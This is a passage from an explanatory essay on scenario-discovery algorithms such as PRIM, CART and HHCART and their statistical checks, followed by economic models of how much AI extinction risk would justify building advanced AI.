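By default, PRIM would return the densest box. Every case in that box is too expensive, but it misses half of the expensive cases and takes six conditions to describe. Bryant and Lempert chose an earlier box in the sequence, which the tutorial identifies as number 21. Its density is 23 points lower, but its coverage is 25 points higher and it takes four conditions to describe instead of six. That seems a good tradeoff for a policymaker who wants to know what to watch for.

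### Checking whether a limit is real

Four conditions may still be too many, if one of them is there by luck. The risk of that grows as the box shrinks. Arzamasov and Böhm give the number of cases in a candidate slice after j cuts as

α × (1 − α)^j × N,

where N is the number of cases at the start. With 882 cases, α at 10% and 20 cuts already made, each slice holds about 11 cases. The variance of the measured share of cases of interest in a slice is μ(1 − μ) ÷ n, where μ is the true share and n the number of cases. If the true share is one half, a slice of 11 has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. PRIM compares 18 such slices and removes the one that looks worst, so sooner or later it will remove one that only looked bad by chance.

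Bryant and Lempert proposed two checks. One is a resampling test, in which the analyst reruns PRIM on random samples of the data and counts how often each input appears in a comparable box. The tutorial did this ten times for box 21. The limits on biomass supply, demand elasticity and the backstop price appeared every time, and the limit on production cost appeared nine times. Two other inputs appeared twice each, and the remaining three never appeared.

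The other check gives each limit a "quasi-p-value", which estimates how likely it is that PRIM would have gained as much density by luck. Without the limit on production cost, box 21 would hold 95 cases, 68 of them (71.6%) of interest. With the limit, it holds 87 cases, 67 of them of interest. If you drew 87 cases at random, each with a 71.6% chance of being of interest, you would get 67 or more about 16% of the time. This limit's quasi-p-value is therefore about 0.16, so the gain from it could easily be luck. For the other three limits, the quasi-p-values are all below 0.00001.

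The two checks seem to disagree about production cost, since a limit that reappears in nine out of ten resamples doesn't look like luck. But resampling only measures how often PRIM limits an input, not how much the limit improves the box. This limit excludes costs below about $73, the bottom twelfth of the range, and removes eight cases from the box, one of which is of interest. PRIM may well choose it reliably and still gain very little. The tutorial drops the limit, which raises coverage by one point and lowers density by five.

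The "quasi" matters because an ordinary p-value assumes that somebody chose the limit before looking at the data, whereas PRIM chose it from many candidates because it raised density. According to the documentation of sdtoolkit, the software Bryant wrote for scenario discovery, the calculation rests on assumptions that are "likely not actually met". A large quasi-p-value is therefore a good reason to drop a limit, but a value of 0.03 is weaker evidence for keeping one than it would be in an ordinary test. Values like the 0.00001 here are small enough to tolerate a large error in the calculation.

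Stronger protections are available but require more computing. Arzamasov and Böhm's version of PRIM sets aside a second group of cases and uses them to measure the density of each box, so that a cut that looks good only by chance in the first group isn't counted as an improvement. Bumping runs PRIM on many random samples of the cases, each time with a random subset of the inputs, and keeps only the boxes that no other box beats on both coverage and density. If the model is slow to run, the analyst can train a statistical model on the existing cases, use it to label a large number of new ones, and run PRIM on those. Arzamasov and Böhm found that this reduced the number of simulations needed by 75% on average.

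### The scenario that came out

With the weak limit removed, the renewable fuel policy is likely to cost too much when three conditions hold together: the supply of low-cost biomass is below about 756 million tons, the backstop price (the price of the replacement when that biomass runs short) is above about $150 a ton, and the elasticity of transport demand is between about −0.42 and −0.2, which means drivers cut back relatively little when fuel prices rise.

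None of the three limits predicts high costs well by itself. The limit on demand elasticity covers about 37% of that input's range, or roughly 326 of the 882 cases. Even if all 89 expensive cases fell among them, the density would be only 27%. The maximum density is lower for the other two limits, at about 22% for the backstop price and 18% for biomass supply. Combining all three limits gives a density of 72%. Outside the box, the policy costs too much in only 21 of 787 cases, or less than 3%.

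(As with the Colorado River, the 72% is a share of the sampled cases and not a probability. Bryant and Lempert also marked cases by high cost, so the box doesn't show that another policy would have been cheaper.)

The tutorial then searches the 787 remaining cases for a second box but finds none that meets the software's minimum score of 0.8. The best candidate scores 0.354. The tutorial calls this score coverage, but coverage would be a fraction of the 21 remaining cases of interest, and no whole number out of 21 gives 0.354. The score must be density, with 17 cases of interest among the 48 cases in the box.

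The second box's density of 35% is poor for a scenario, but it is about 13 times the density of the remaining cases as a whole, and the box holds 17 of the 21 expensive cases that the first one missed. Together, the two boxes cover 85 of the 89 expensive cases, or 96%, at a density of 59%. The tutorial leaves the second box out, which suits an analyst who wants a short and reliable story. An analyst who worries more about unexpected failures might well keep it, and would only have to lower the minimum that excludes it.

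## Where box-shaped scenarios mislead and what the alternatives do

A PRIM box gives each input its own range, but failures often depend on how the inputs combine. In the deploy-or-pause example, the boundary p × r = 1% is a curve, and the box "p below 2%" misses nearly half of the failures. Other algorithms can draw slanted boundaries, produce several boxes at once or estimate a probability of failure for each case. Most of their results are harder to explain to decision-makers.

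### Slanted and curved boundaries

Sometimes the analyst can straighten the boundary before running any algorithm. If the developer adds the product p × r as an input, the single limit "p × r below 1%" describes every failure and nothing else. The product is also easy to explain, because it is the probability of catastrophe that the pause removes. The Colorado River analysts did something similar when they described Lake Mead's failures by the average flow in the worst eight-year drought, which they calculated from each sequence of flows. But this only works if somebody already suspects which combination of inputs matters.

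PCA-PRIM, which Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2013, looks for a combination of inputs automatically. It rotates the inputs using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and then runs PRIM along the new axes. A region that slanted across the old axes may line up with the new ones. Ter Horst (2025), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, points out that the method applies one rotation to the whole dataset. It therefore can't follow a boundary that slants differently in different places. Dalal and colleagues reported poor results on regions shaped like pentagons, rings and circles.

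The price is that each limit now applies to a weighted sum of inputs. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, give an invented example of a slanted rule:

0.6 × GDP growth − 0.4 × fuel price + 1.2 × investment risk ≤ 2.5.

A minister can see whether fuel prices have passed a limit, but would need an analyst to say whether this sum has.

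Logistic regression also uses a weighted sum, but it estimates q, the probability that a case is of interest:

ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the inputs, and the software chooses the weights b to fit the cases. The analyst picks a value of q, such as 50%, and draws the boundary where the formula gives that value. The course notes *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery* list the method's strengths as familiarity, readable coefficients and probabilities, and its weakness as the straight boundary.

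In the deploy-or-pause example, a straight line in p and r fits the boundary badly, but a straight line in their logarithms fits it perfectly because ln p + ln r is constant along the boundary. With a perfect fit, the weights grow for as long as the software keeps improving the fit, so their values mean little even though the line is in the right place. Like density, q describes the sampled cases and is not a forecast. Ter Horst and colleagues consider the benefits and drawbacks of logistic regression compared with PRIM still unclear.

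### Separate failure regions and greedy search

A box allows only one range per input, so it can't separate out the failures of a plan that fails at both low and high values of an input. In the earlier variant where the pause removes a fraction of the risk equal to 54% minus p, pausing is wrong when p is below 1.9% or above 52%. Any single box that covers both sets of failures also covers the values between them, where pausing is right. PRIM needs a separate search for each set.

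Classification and regression trees (CART) can find several regions in one run. The algorithm splits the cases in two, using the input and threshold that best separate the cases of interest from the rest. It then splits each part the same way until the parts are small or nearly uniform.

With p between 0 and 10% and r between 0 and 100%, CART first splits the cases at p = 1.9% (if the tie between p and r again goes to p). It then splits the remaining cases at r = 18%. This gives nearly the same two boxes that PRIM found in two searches. Their joint coverage and density are both about 87%, compared with 90% and 83% for PRIM's. Further splits would add smaller and smaller boxes along the curve, like a staircase. For any given settings, CART produces one finished result, whereas PRIM produces a sequence of boxes to choose from.

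Both algorithms are greedy, meaning they pick the best next cut without planning further ahead, but PRIM makes much smaller cuts. *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* (Kwakkel and Cunningham, 2016) describes PRIM as a hill-climbing algorithm, which can stop at a local optimum or fail to find a direction for improvement where the objective function is flat.

Suppose a plan fails when exactly one of two inputs is in the upper half of its range. Half the cases fail in every slice of either input, so removing a slice doesn't change the density of failures. If the model has 28 other inputs that don't matter, PRIM compares 60 slices, only four of which belong to the two relevant inputs, and which slice it removes is a matter of chance. On average, it would cut irrelevant inputs about 14 times before first cutting a relevant one. If each cut removes 5% of the remaining cases, those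 14 cuts would discard about half of all cases.

Many-objective search compares whole boxes instead of building one box a cut at a time. *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2019) uses an evolutionary algorithm that starts with a population of boxes and repeatedly alters and recombines them, keeping those that no other box beats on coverage, density and the number of restricted inputs taken together. The paper compares this with a more thorough use of PRIM, in which the analyst runs PRIM separately on different combinations of the important inputs and merges the results.

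Kwakkel tested both methods on two datasets, one of them the renewable fuel data. The evolutionary search scored slightly better on all three criteria, but both methods found essentially the same regions, so greedy search probably did little harm in these tests. The evolutionary search also produces boxes, which are as easy to read as PRIM's. Its main drawback is computing time.

### Few cases, spurious limits and shifting densities

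Rare failures are difficult for every method. If a plan fails in 1% of the sampled range, 1,000 cases contain about 10 failures. PRIM's usual minimum box holds 5% of the cases, or 50, so even if it holds every failure, only about 20% of the cases in it are failures. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn cases fails, failures could still fill up to about 0.3% of the range, at the 95% confidence level.

Analysts can get more cases of interest by loosening the definition of failure. In the renewable fuel study, Bryant and Lempert set the cost threshold at the worst 10% of cases (chart in Lempert 2016, in *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV*). This gave them 89 cases but defined "too expensive" relative to the other cases. A government with a fixed budget would need to reclassify the cases against its budget and repeat the search. Running more simulations near the known failures avoids that problem. Van Droffelaar's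 2020 method, which ter Horst and colleagues describe, does this by adapting the sampling during the search. It can still miss failures in a region where the early cases included none.

With few cases, PRIM also finds limits that aren't real. Kwakkel repeatedly resampled the renewable fuel data, matching boxes by density, and found that PRIM restricted each of the nine inputs in at least 80% of the runs. In the tutorial's check on box 21, PRIM never restricted three of the inputs, probably because Kwakkel was matching a denser box with more limits. Resampling can also exaggerate the problem, because each resample contains fewer distinct cases. Bryant and Lempert warned of this in a passage that Lempert reproduces.

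Changing the algorithm doesn't remove the risk. CART can also fit random variation, and small changes in the data can greatly alter its splits. Kwakkel's evolutionary search rejects a box if any of its limits has a poor quasi-p-value, but that test has the weaknesses described earlier.

Density also depends on the ranges that the analyst chose to sample, including the ranges of inputs that the box doesn't mention. The box "p below 2%" has no limit on r, yet its density changes with the range of r:

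| Range of p | Range of r | Density of "p below 2%" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0–100% | 85% | 51% |
| 0–10% | 0–50% | 100% | 38% |
| 0–10% | 40–100% | 74% | 97% |
| 0–20% | 0–100% | 85% | 42% |

Extending the range of p adds failures outside the box, which lowers coverage but leaves density unchanged. No algorithm can correct for this, so an analyst who reports a density of 85% should report the sampled ranges next to it.

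### Failures that unfold over time

Analysts commonly classify a case by the final value of one output, so two reservoirs that end 2060 at the same level count as the same even if one ran dry in 2035. *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering* (Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser, 2024) instead groups cases in which several outputs follow similar paths over time, then searches for the input conditions behind each group. Earlier versions of the method followed only one output. The paper's example is a simulated protest movement that can grow, decline or escalate into violence.

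The groups are easier to turn into stories than a single end value. But the reader has to remember several scenarios instead of one, and the analyst has to check that they differ. Steinmann and colleagues warn that scenarios from a model may not be recognisably distinct.

The clustering algorithm groups cases by the shape of their paths. For someone choosing between two options, the better option can therefore differ within a group or be the same across two groups. An analyst who uses clustering should still record which option is better in each case.

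### Testing the algorithms on known shapes

In 2008, Lempert, Bryant and Bankes at RAND compared PRIM with CART on four artificial datasets. The cases of interest formed simple shapes, tapered or intersecting barrels, in spaces of three and ten dimensions. The researchers had drawn the shapes, so they could check how well each algorithm recovered them. CART had the advantage of running without human judgement, but it tended to produce too many boxes, and choosing the best split at each step could make it miss the overall pattern. The study also set out coverage, density and interpretability as the three criteria for a scenario.

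Researchers who later proposed new algorithms mostly made up their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. To provide a common standard, Ter Horst and colleagues built a library of eight shapes. Five are two-dimensional (a rotated rectangle, a barbell, a radial segment, a sine wave and a star) and three are three-dimensional (a barbell, a radial segment and a saddle). Their boundaries slant, slant differently in different places, or curve, which should make all of them hard for PRIM and CART.

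The library can make each shape harder in two ways. It can make the boundary fuzzy by relabeling some points just outside the shape as cases of interest, with the chance of relabeling falling as the distance grows. It can also add irrelevant inputs, up to a total of 30 inputs.

They recommend testing a new algorithm in stages:

1. Choose an algorithm that should fix a known weakness of the existing ones.
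2. Settle how to measure coverage, density, interpretability and running time, in the same way for every algorithm.
3. Compare it with PRIM and CART on simple shapes that people can inspect by eye. If it does no better, go back to step 1.
4. Add irrelevant inputs and see whether it still finds the shape in a reasonable time.
5. Try it on a real policy model.

Running time matters because analysts often search for scenarios during meetings with the people affected, where they need an answer within seconds or tens of seconds.

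To demonstrate this, they compared HHCART(D), a version of CART that can make slanted splits, with PRIM and ordinary CART on the rotated rectangle and the barbell, using 10,000 points and a moderately fuzzy boundary. At each split, HHCART(D) calculates a few slanted directions from the data and uses the best one if it separates the cases better than the best ordinary split. PRIM peeled 5% at a time, and they chose its boxes by hand.

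| Shape | Algorithm | Coverage | Density | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 79% | 80% | 1 box |
| Rectangle | CART | 70% | 86% | 3 boxes |
| Rectangle | HHCART(D) | 80% | 84% | 2 slanted regions |
| Barbell | PRIM | 68% | 93% | 2 boxes |
| Barbell | CART | 77% | 90% | 4 boxes |
| Barbell | HHCART(D), 4 levels of splits | 88% | 79% | 1 region with 4 slanted limits |
| Barbell | HHCART(D), 6 levels of splits | 83% | 83% | 3 regions with 7 slanted limits |

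HHCART(D) didn't find the four slanted lines that would have described the rectangle perfectly. It tests only a few directions at each split and can't optimize several splits together. On the barbell, PRIM found the two round ends but left out the bar between them.

Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice, but the table supports this less strongly than their wording suggests. On the rectangle, HHCART(D) beat the chosen PRIM box by one point on coverage and four on density. On the barbell, one algorithm had higher coverage and the other had higher density. The case for PRIM therefore depends on how easy its boxes are to read. The researchers assessed this by counting regions and looking at how complicated the rules were, but they acknowledge that nobody has a good general measure of it. The comparison also covers only two of the eight shapes and leaves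 out PCA-PRIM, which should suit a rotated rectangle.

In a thesis, Ter Horst screened six algorithms with slanted splits, picked HHCART(D), and compared it with PRIM, CART and PCA-PRIM on models that included one of the European Union's energy transition. On the energy model, HHCART(D) produced long rules that, on inspection, amounted to ordinary limits on one input. The extra complexity added no information, which is a stronger reason to prefer PRIM than the small differences on the rectangle. Still, both studies tested greedy trees, and a method that chose its slanted splits jointly might do better.

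### Whether the scenarios help people decide

A National Science Foundation grant that began in 2009 included workshops to test whether the algorithms' measures of interpretability match what decision makers can interpret. In 2026, ter Horst and colleagues were still calling for better measures. They cite advice from Schwartz, a writer on scenario planning, to use no more than three or four scenarios, each built on two or three uncertainties.

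*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which participants judged scenarios that algorithms had found in simulation results. Some scenarios were described by the original inputs and others by rotated ones, as in PCA-PRIM. Participants liked the greater accuracy and simplicity that rotation can bring, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in concept. They would probably accept a combination of two fuel prices more readily than a fuel price combined with a birth rate. They should also accept the product p × r, since both inputs describe the same risk.

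Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts about simulated scenarios and scenarios written with traditional, qualitative methods. The experts found the traditional ones easier to understand and more useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought the simulated ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing tradeoffs and making choices. These are opinions, so they don't show that either kind led to better choices.

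*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that did look at choices. Participants had to recommend a fishery management strategy that balanced several goals under great uncertainty. *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023), a report of a talk by Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, describes the set-up. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two computer dashboards. One presented the future as a set of scenarios without probabilities, and the other presented forecasts with probabilities. Eighteen of the possible strategies had a relatively high expected value, and five of those were also robust, meaning they did well over a wide range of futures.

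The two groups explored the options in similar ways, and found strategies with high expected value equally often. The scenario group chose the robust strategies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. People in the forecast group were more likely to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it. Only the forecast group saw the probabilities, which didn't appear to help.

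Columbia Climate School's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the original description of the research, describes a plan to give participants a list of strategies that left out the best one, which adapts as conditions change. The researchers expected scenarios to help people invent it. In the published experiment, the two groups explored to a similar extent, and the benefit appeared only in which option people chose.

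Whether the scenario group chose better depends on how much a bad worst case should count. Someone who trusts the probabilities and cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the five robust strategies to the other 13, unless their expected values differ. The experiment compared scenarios with forecasts in general, and didn't test whether a PRIM box leads to better choices than a CART tree or a plain list of switching values.

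Scenarios can also mislead people about likelihood. In the talk, Parker warned of the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed combination of events feels more likely than one of the events alone. Every box with several limits is such a combination. In the renewable fuel study, 11% of the sampled cases meet all three of the scenario's conditions, while about 37% meet the one on transport demand. A reader who finds the full story more convincing may wrongly think it is more likely than that single condition. Parker also noted that presenting a rare future next to common ones can make them all seem equally likely.

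This evidence is thin for methods that governments have used for years. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 23 distinct ways to create scenarios, few of which have been tested for effectiveness. According to Maven's Notebook, Parker explained the shortage of evidence by saying that few people make such decisions, their time is expensive, and the tasks are hard to reproduce in an experiment.

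### Conditions missing from the model

All these algorithms search the results of a model, so they can't find a condition that the model leaves out. Suppose that a year's pause would also cause some of the developer's safety staff to leave, a loss of 1 unit that the model omits. The pause would then have to prevent 2 units of loss to be worthwhile, and deploying would be better in about 522 of the 1,000 cases instead of 330. PRIM's two boxes, "p below 2%" and "r below 20%", would still hold 360 cases, and pausing would now be wrong in all of them. But another 162 failures would lie outside the boxes, compared with 32 in the model. The analyst would report 90% coverage, when the true figure would be 69%.

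An analyst could not find the error in the data, because the same cost is missing from every case. More simulations would only make the 90% more precise. The same applies to a wrong formula. An analyst can include several versions of the model and treat the choice between them as another uncertain input, but somebody has to think of each version first.

Derbyshire and colleagues describe this as the difference between a "small world", whose possibilities people can list completely, and a "large world", where new ones can emerge. A set of sampled cases is always a small world, even when the decision has to be made in a large one. Lempert suggests using each round of testing to ask which factors outside the current model would make the plan fail. For the Colorado River study, whose model covered the river and its reservoirs, he proposed adding an economic model to see whether markets could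 move water between users in the driest futures.

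## How much catastrophe risk would justify building advanced AI

In the deploy-or-pause example, a catastrophe is assumed to be 100 times as bad as a year's delay. People who ask whether to build advanced AI at all have to work out such a ratio themselves, by weighing everyone's death against faster growth, better medicine and longer lives. The result depends heavily on how they value each of these.

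Three economists and a philosopher have published models of this choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction; a journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do the same with faster growth and more ways for AI to go wrong. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life instead of consumption. None of the models predicts the risk. Each gives the highest risk at which building AI is still better than not building it, which is a switching value. (The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this a person's "Faust parameter".)

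Most of their results come from the same short calculation. Suppose that building AI kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, and that being dead has a value of zero. The two options tie when (1 − x) × (value of a future with successful AI) equals the value of a future without AI, so

x = 1 − (value without AI ÷ value with successful AI).

If successful AI would double the value of the future, the switching value is 50%. If it would add 1%, the switching value is about 1%. The disagreement between the models is therefore about how much better the future would be, and it is enormous:

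| Model | Main assumptions | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | 10% growth, risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones | The same, and AI halves the death rate | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, risk aversion of 1 | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, risk aversion of 2 | 0.001% |
| Bostrom | Life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | 97% |
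| Bostrom | Life expectancy rises from 40 to 60 years | 33% |

### Growth against a yearly risk

Jones also has a simpler model, in which the risk builds up for as long as people use the AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g and carries a hazard δ, the chance that humanity ends in that year. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Jones imagines a planner who chooses T to make the expected value of the outcome,

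e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT)),

as high as possible. Here u(c) is utility, the value of a year lived at consumption c.

One more year of use costs δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything times what there is to lose. It gains g × c × u′(c), the extra consumption times the value of one more unit of it. Dividing both by c × u′(c) gives the rule: keep using the AI as long as

δ × v < g, where v = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)).

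The quantity v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones divides a typical US value of $250,000 for a year of life by consumption of about $40,000 a person, which gives roughly 6. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, the switching hazard is 10% ÷ 6, or 1.67% a year. At a hazard of 1% a year people should use the AI, and at 2% they should shut it down at once.

How long they should use it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. When relative risk aversion is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility has an upper limit.

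As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and at a hazard of 1% they should stop when v reaches 10. With log utility, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With risk aversion of 2, v reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher. That takes 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is 4%.

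The paper's often-quoted one-in-three figure assumes a hazard of exactly 1% a year. With log utility and a hazard of 1.6%, the planner stops using AI after two and a half years and accepts a total risk of about 4%, while at 0.5% the planner continues for 140 years and accepts 50%. The safer AI carries more total risk because it is worth using for much longer. With risk aversion of 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the hazard.

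Jones calls the hazards of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and the 10% growth rate is deliberately generous to AI, since US growth has averaged about 2% for 150 years. The figure of 6 for v is better supported, but it is an average. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the US average has a v of 2.5 and a switching hazard of 4% a year, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and a switching hazard of about 0.8%. If the hazard were 2%, only the poorer person should want the AI, even if they agreed on every fact about it.

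### How quickly extra consumption loses its value

Jones's second model has a single risk at the start. If humanity survives it, consumption grows at 10% a year forever instead of 2%. The planner should accept a risk of up to 35% when risk aversion is 1.01 (almost log utility), 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3.

The middle figure shows where the limit comes from. Measured in years of today's consumption, a year today is worth 6 and a year at the ceiling of utility is worth 7. Jones discounts future years at 2%, combining 1% for impatience (after allowing for births) and 1% for the death rate, so a future spent entirely at the ceiling is worth 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350. An ordinary future with 2% growth falls short of that by 25 and is worth 325. A future with 10% growth falls short by about 8 and is worth about 342. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 325 ÷ 342, or roughly 4.9%.

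Ordinary growth already provides 325 of a possible 350 units of utility, so AI can add at most 25, however rich it makes people. Jones calculates that even if consumption became infinite at once, the acceptable risk would rise only from 4.9% to 7.1%. With nearly log utility, which has hardly any ceiling, the same change would raise it from 35% to 93%.

Growiec and Prettner compare growth of 1.75% a year without AI to 30% with it, and discount the future at 3%. In their model, growth can reach 30% only if AI takes over the important decisions, because humans would make them too slowly. They find that a planner should accept an immediate risk of extinction of up to 45% with risk aversion of 1, 0.28% with 1.5, and 0.001% with 2. One sentence in the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table and discussion give 0.28%. They consider 1.5 realistic, and conclude that the planner would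 avoid such AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

The acceptable risk depends much less on AI's growth rate than on risk aversion. With risk aversion of 1.5, raising the growth rate from 5% to 40% a year increases the acceptable risk from 0.11% to 0.30%. Lowering risk aversion from 1.5 to 1 multiplies the acceptable risk by about 160.

But why is 0.001% so far below the 4.9% that Jones gets with the same risk aversion? Most of the gap comes from the value of a year of life. Jones adjusts his utility function so that a year of life is always worth 6 years of consumption today. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the minimum consumption that keeps a person alive, and let the value of a life-year follow from that. Their published figures imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that minimum. From there you can work out what a year of life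 is worth in their model, and what the acceptable risk would be if it were worth 6 years of consumption instead:

| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a life-year, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk if a life-year is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 432 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

At $40,000 of consumption a year, 432 years of consumption is about $17 million and 47,000 years is about $1.9 billion. Nobody spends anything like that to save a year of life. The starting point is also hard to believe, because it implies a person could stay alive on 85 cents a year. If subsistence costs $500 a year, then with risk aversion of 2 the acceptable risk rises from 0.001% to about 0.7%, and with risk aversion of 1.5 it rises to about 7%.

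Higher risk aversion lowers the acceptable risk in every version, so the direction of Growiec and Prettner's result holds. The demand for near-perfect safety is less well supported. They advise caution themselves, because applying this kind of utility function to extinction is "uncharted territory". One could also defend a very high value by arguing that losing all of humanity is worse than the same number of separate deaths, but that claim needs its own argument and shouldn't come from the units used to measure consumption.

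These value assumptions can matter more to the decision than the risk estimate does. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey in which the median expert put AI's existential risk at 5%. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner who accepts that estimate should build advanced AI if they have log utility, but not if their risk aversion is 1.5. Both conclusions stay the same if the estimate is 1% or 40%.

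### Whether AI would lengthen lives

If AI can speed up the whole economy, it can probably speed up medicine too. Jones therefore adds a case in which AI halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% with risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with risk aversion of 3.

The earlier sum shows why. A lower death rate reduces the discount on future years from 2% to 1.5%, so a future at the ceiling is worth 7 ÷ 0.015, or about 467, instead of 350. Longer lives therefore add about 117 to the value of the future, while faster growth added only about 17. Each extra dollar is worth less to a person as they get richer, but in this model an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year, apart from discounting. Jones says the gain is in the same units as the risk, because a person can die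 of cancer or of AI and only the total chance of dying matters.

Longer lives would change Growiec and Prettner's results even more. Suppose that their 3% discount rate includes a 1% death rate, and that AI halves that death rate. The acceptable risk then rises to about 17% with risk aversion of either 1.5 or 2, from 0.28% and 0.001% respectively. They agree that a change of this kind would favour building AI, but reply that AI's own risk is probably several orders of magnitude greater than the background risk it could remove. That background risk is extinction from asteroids, pandemics and the like. Jones's 1% a year is ordinary death from disease and old age, which is far more common, so their reply doesn't apply to his argument.

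Bostrom takes longer lives as the main benefit. He compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately with never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average living person about 40 more years. He then assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy when

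(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x can be as high as 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97%. If life expectancy would rise by only 20 years, to 60, the limit is 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%. If life would also be twice as good, the limits are 98.6% and 67%.

The limit is high partly because the model counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3%, the future is worth 1 ÷ (3% + 2.5%), or about 18 years, at a death rate of 2.5%, and 1 ÷ (3% + 0.07%), or about 33 years, at a death rate of 0.07%. The limit then falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom's results with discounting agree with this. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if safety work makes no progress, the best choice is to launch at once when the risk is 20% and never to launch when it is 50%.

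The other assumption is that a life twice as long is exactly twice as good, so in the model a coin flip between doubling your remaining years and dying today is worth the same as declining it. Bostrom says that few people would take that bet, even with an extra $10,000 if they won. His later models therefore count additional years as worth somewhat less than earlier years. If they lose value at the rate he takes from health economics, the break-even chance of death for a doubled life falls from 50% to 40%. For a life 35 times as long, it falls only from 97% to 93%, because that life is still worth about 14 times as much.

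In reply to a critic, Bostrom said the simple model shows only that, under its stated assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to 97%. He said the model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it would be highly misleading to say so. This is a fair description of the arithmetic, but the paper's tables of these limits have "Acceptable AI-risk" in their titles, so readers' confusion is understandable.

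### Whether future people count

Bostrom's model includes only people who are alive now. Suppose we also count later generations, and that they will live a total of 10,000 years for every person alive today if humanity survives, with or without AI. The future is then worth 10,040 years per living person without AI and 11,400 with it, so the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to about 12%. With 100,000 future years per living person, it drops to 1.3%.

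But that example assumes that AI does nothing for later generations. If it multiplied their years of life by 35, as it does for the living, the limit would return to 97%. The limit also depends on how likely humanity is to survive without AI. If other dangers had a 10% chance of preventing the later generations from ever existing, and AI would remove those dangers, the limit would rise from 12% to about 21%. The more future people would benefit from AI, the less counting them lowers the acceptable risk.

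Jones found the same split when he reduced the discount rate, which gives future people more weight. In the case with infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI didn't lengthen lives, but rose from 30% to 91% if it did.

That 91% comes partly from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and with almost no discounting the extra people account for most of the total utility. He uses a second example to show that the effect doesn't depend on permanent population growth. If the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespan, a planner who adds up everyone's utility should accept a risk of up to 50%, though the population in that example also ends up twice as large.

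The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) tests how much the acceptable risk depends on the value of a larger population. In Jones's original model, the planner accepts a risk of about 30%. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year and each additional person counts fully, the planner accepts 52%. If each additional person counts for less as the population grows, the acceptable risk is 36% with a logarithmic formula and 8% with a more cautious one. A reader who doesn't think creating more people is a benefit has little reason to accept Jones's 91%.

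The acceptable risk also depends on who is choosing. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on the value of the far future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already gives governments enough reason to spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

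Jones's 2025 paper calculates that if a statistical life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. A government can therefore justify spending on safety without counting future people. Counting them has more effect on whether it should build the AI at all, as the drop from 97% to 12% shows.

### Objections to the models

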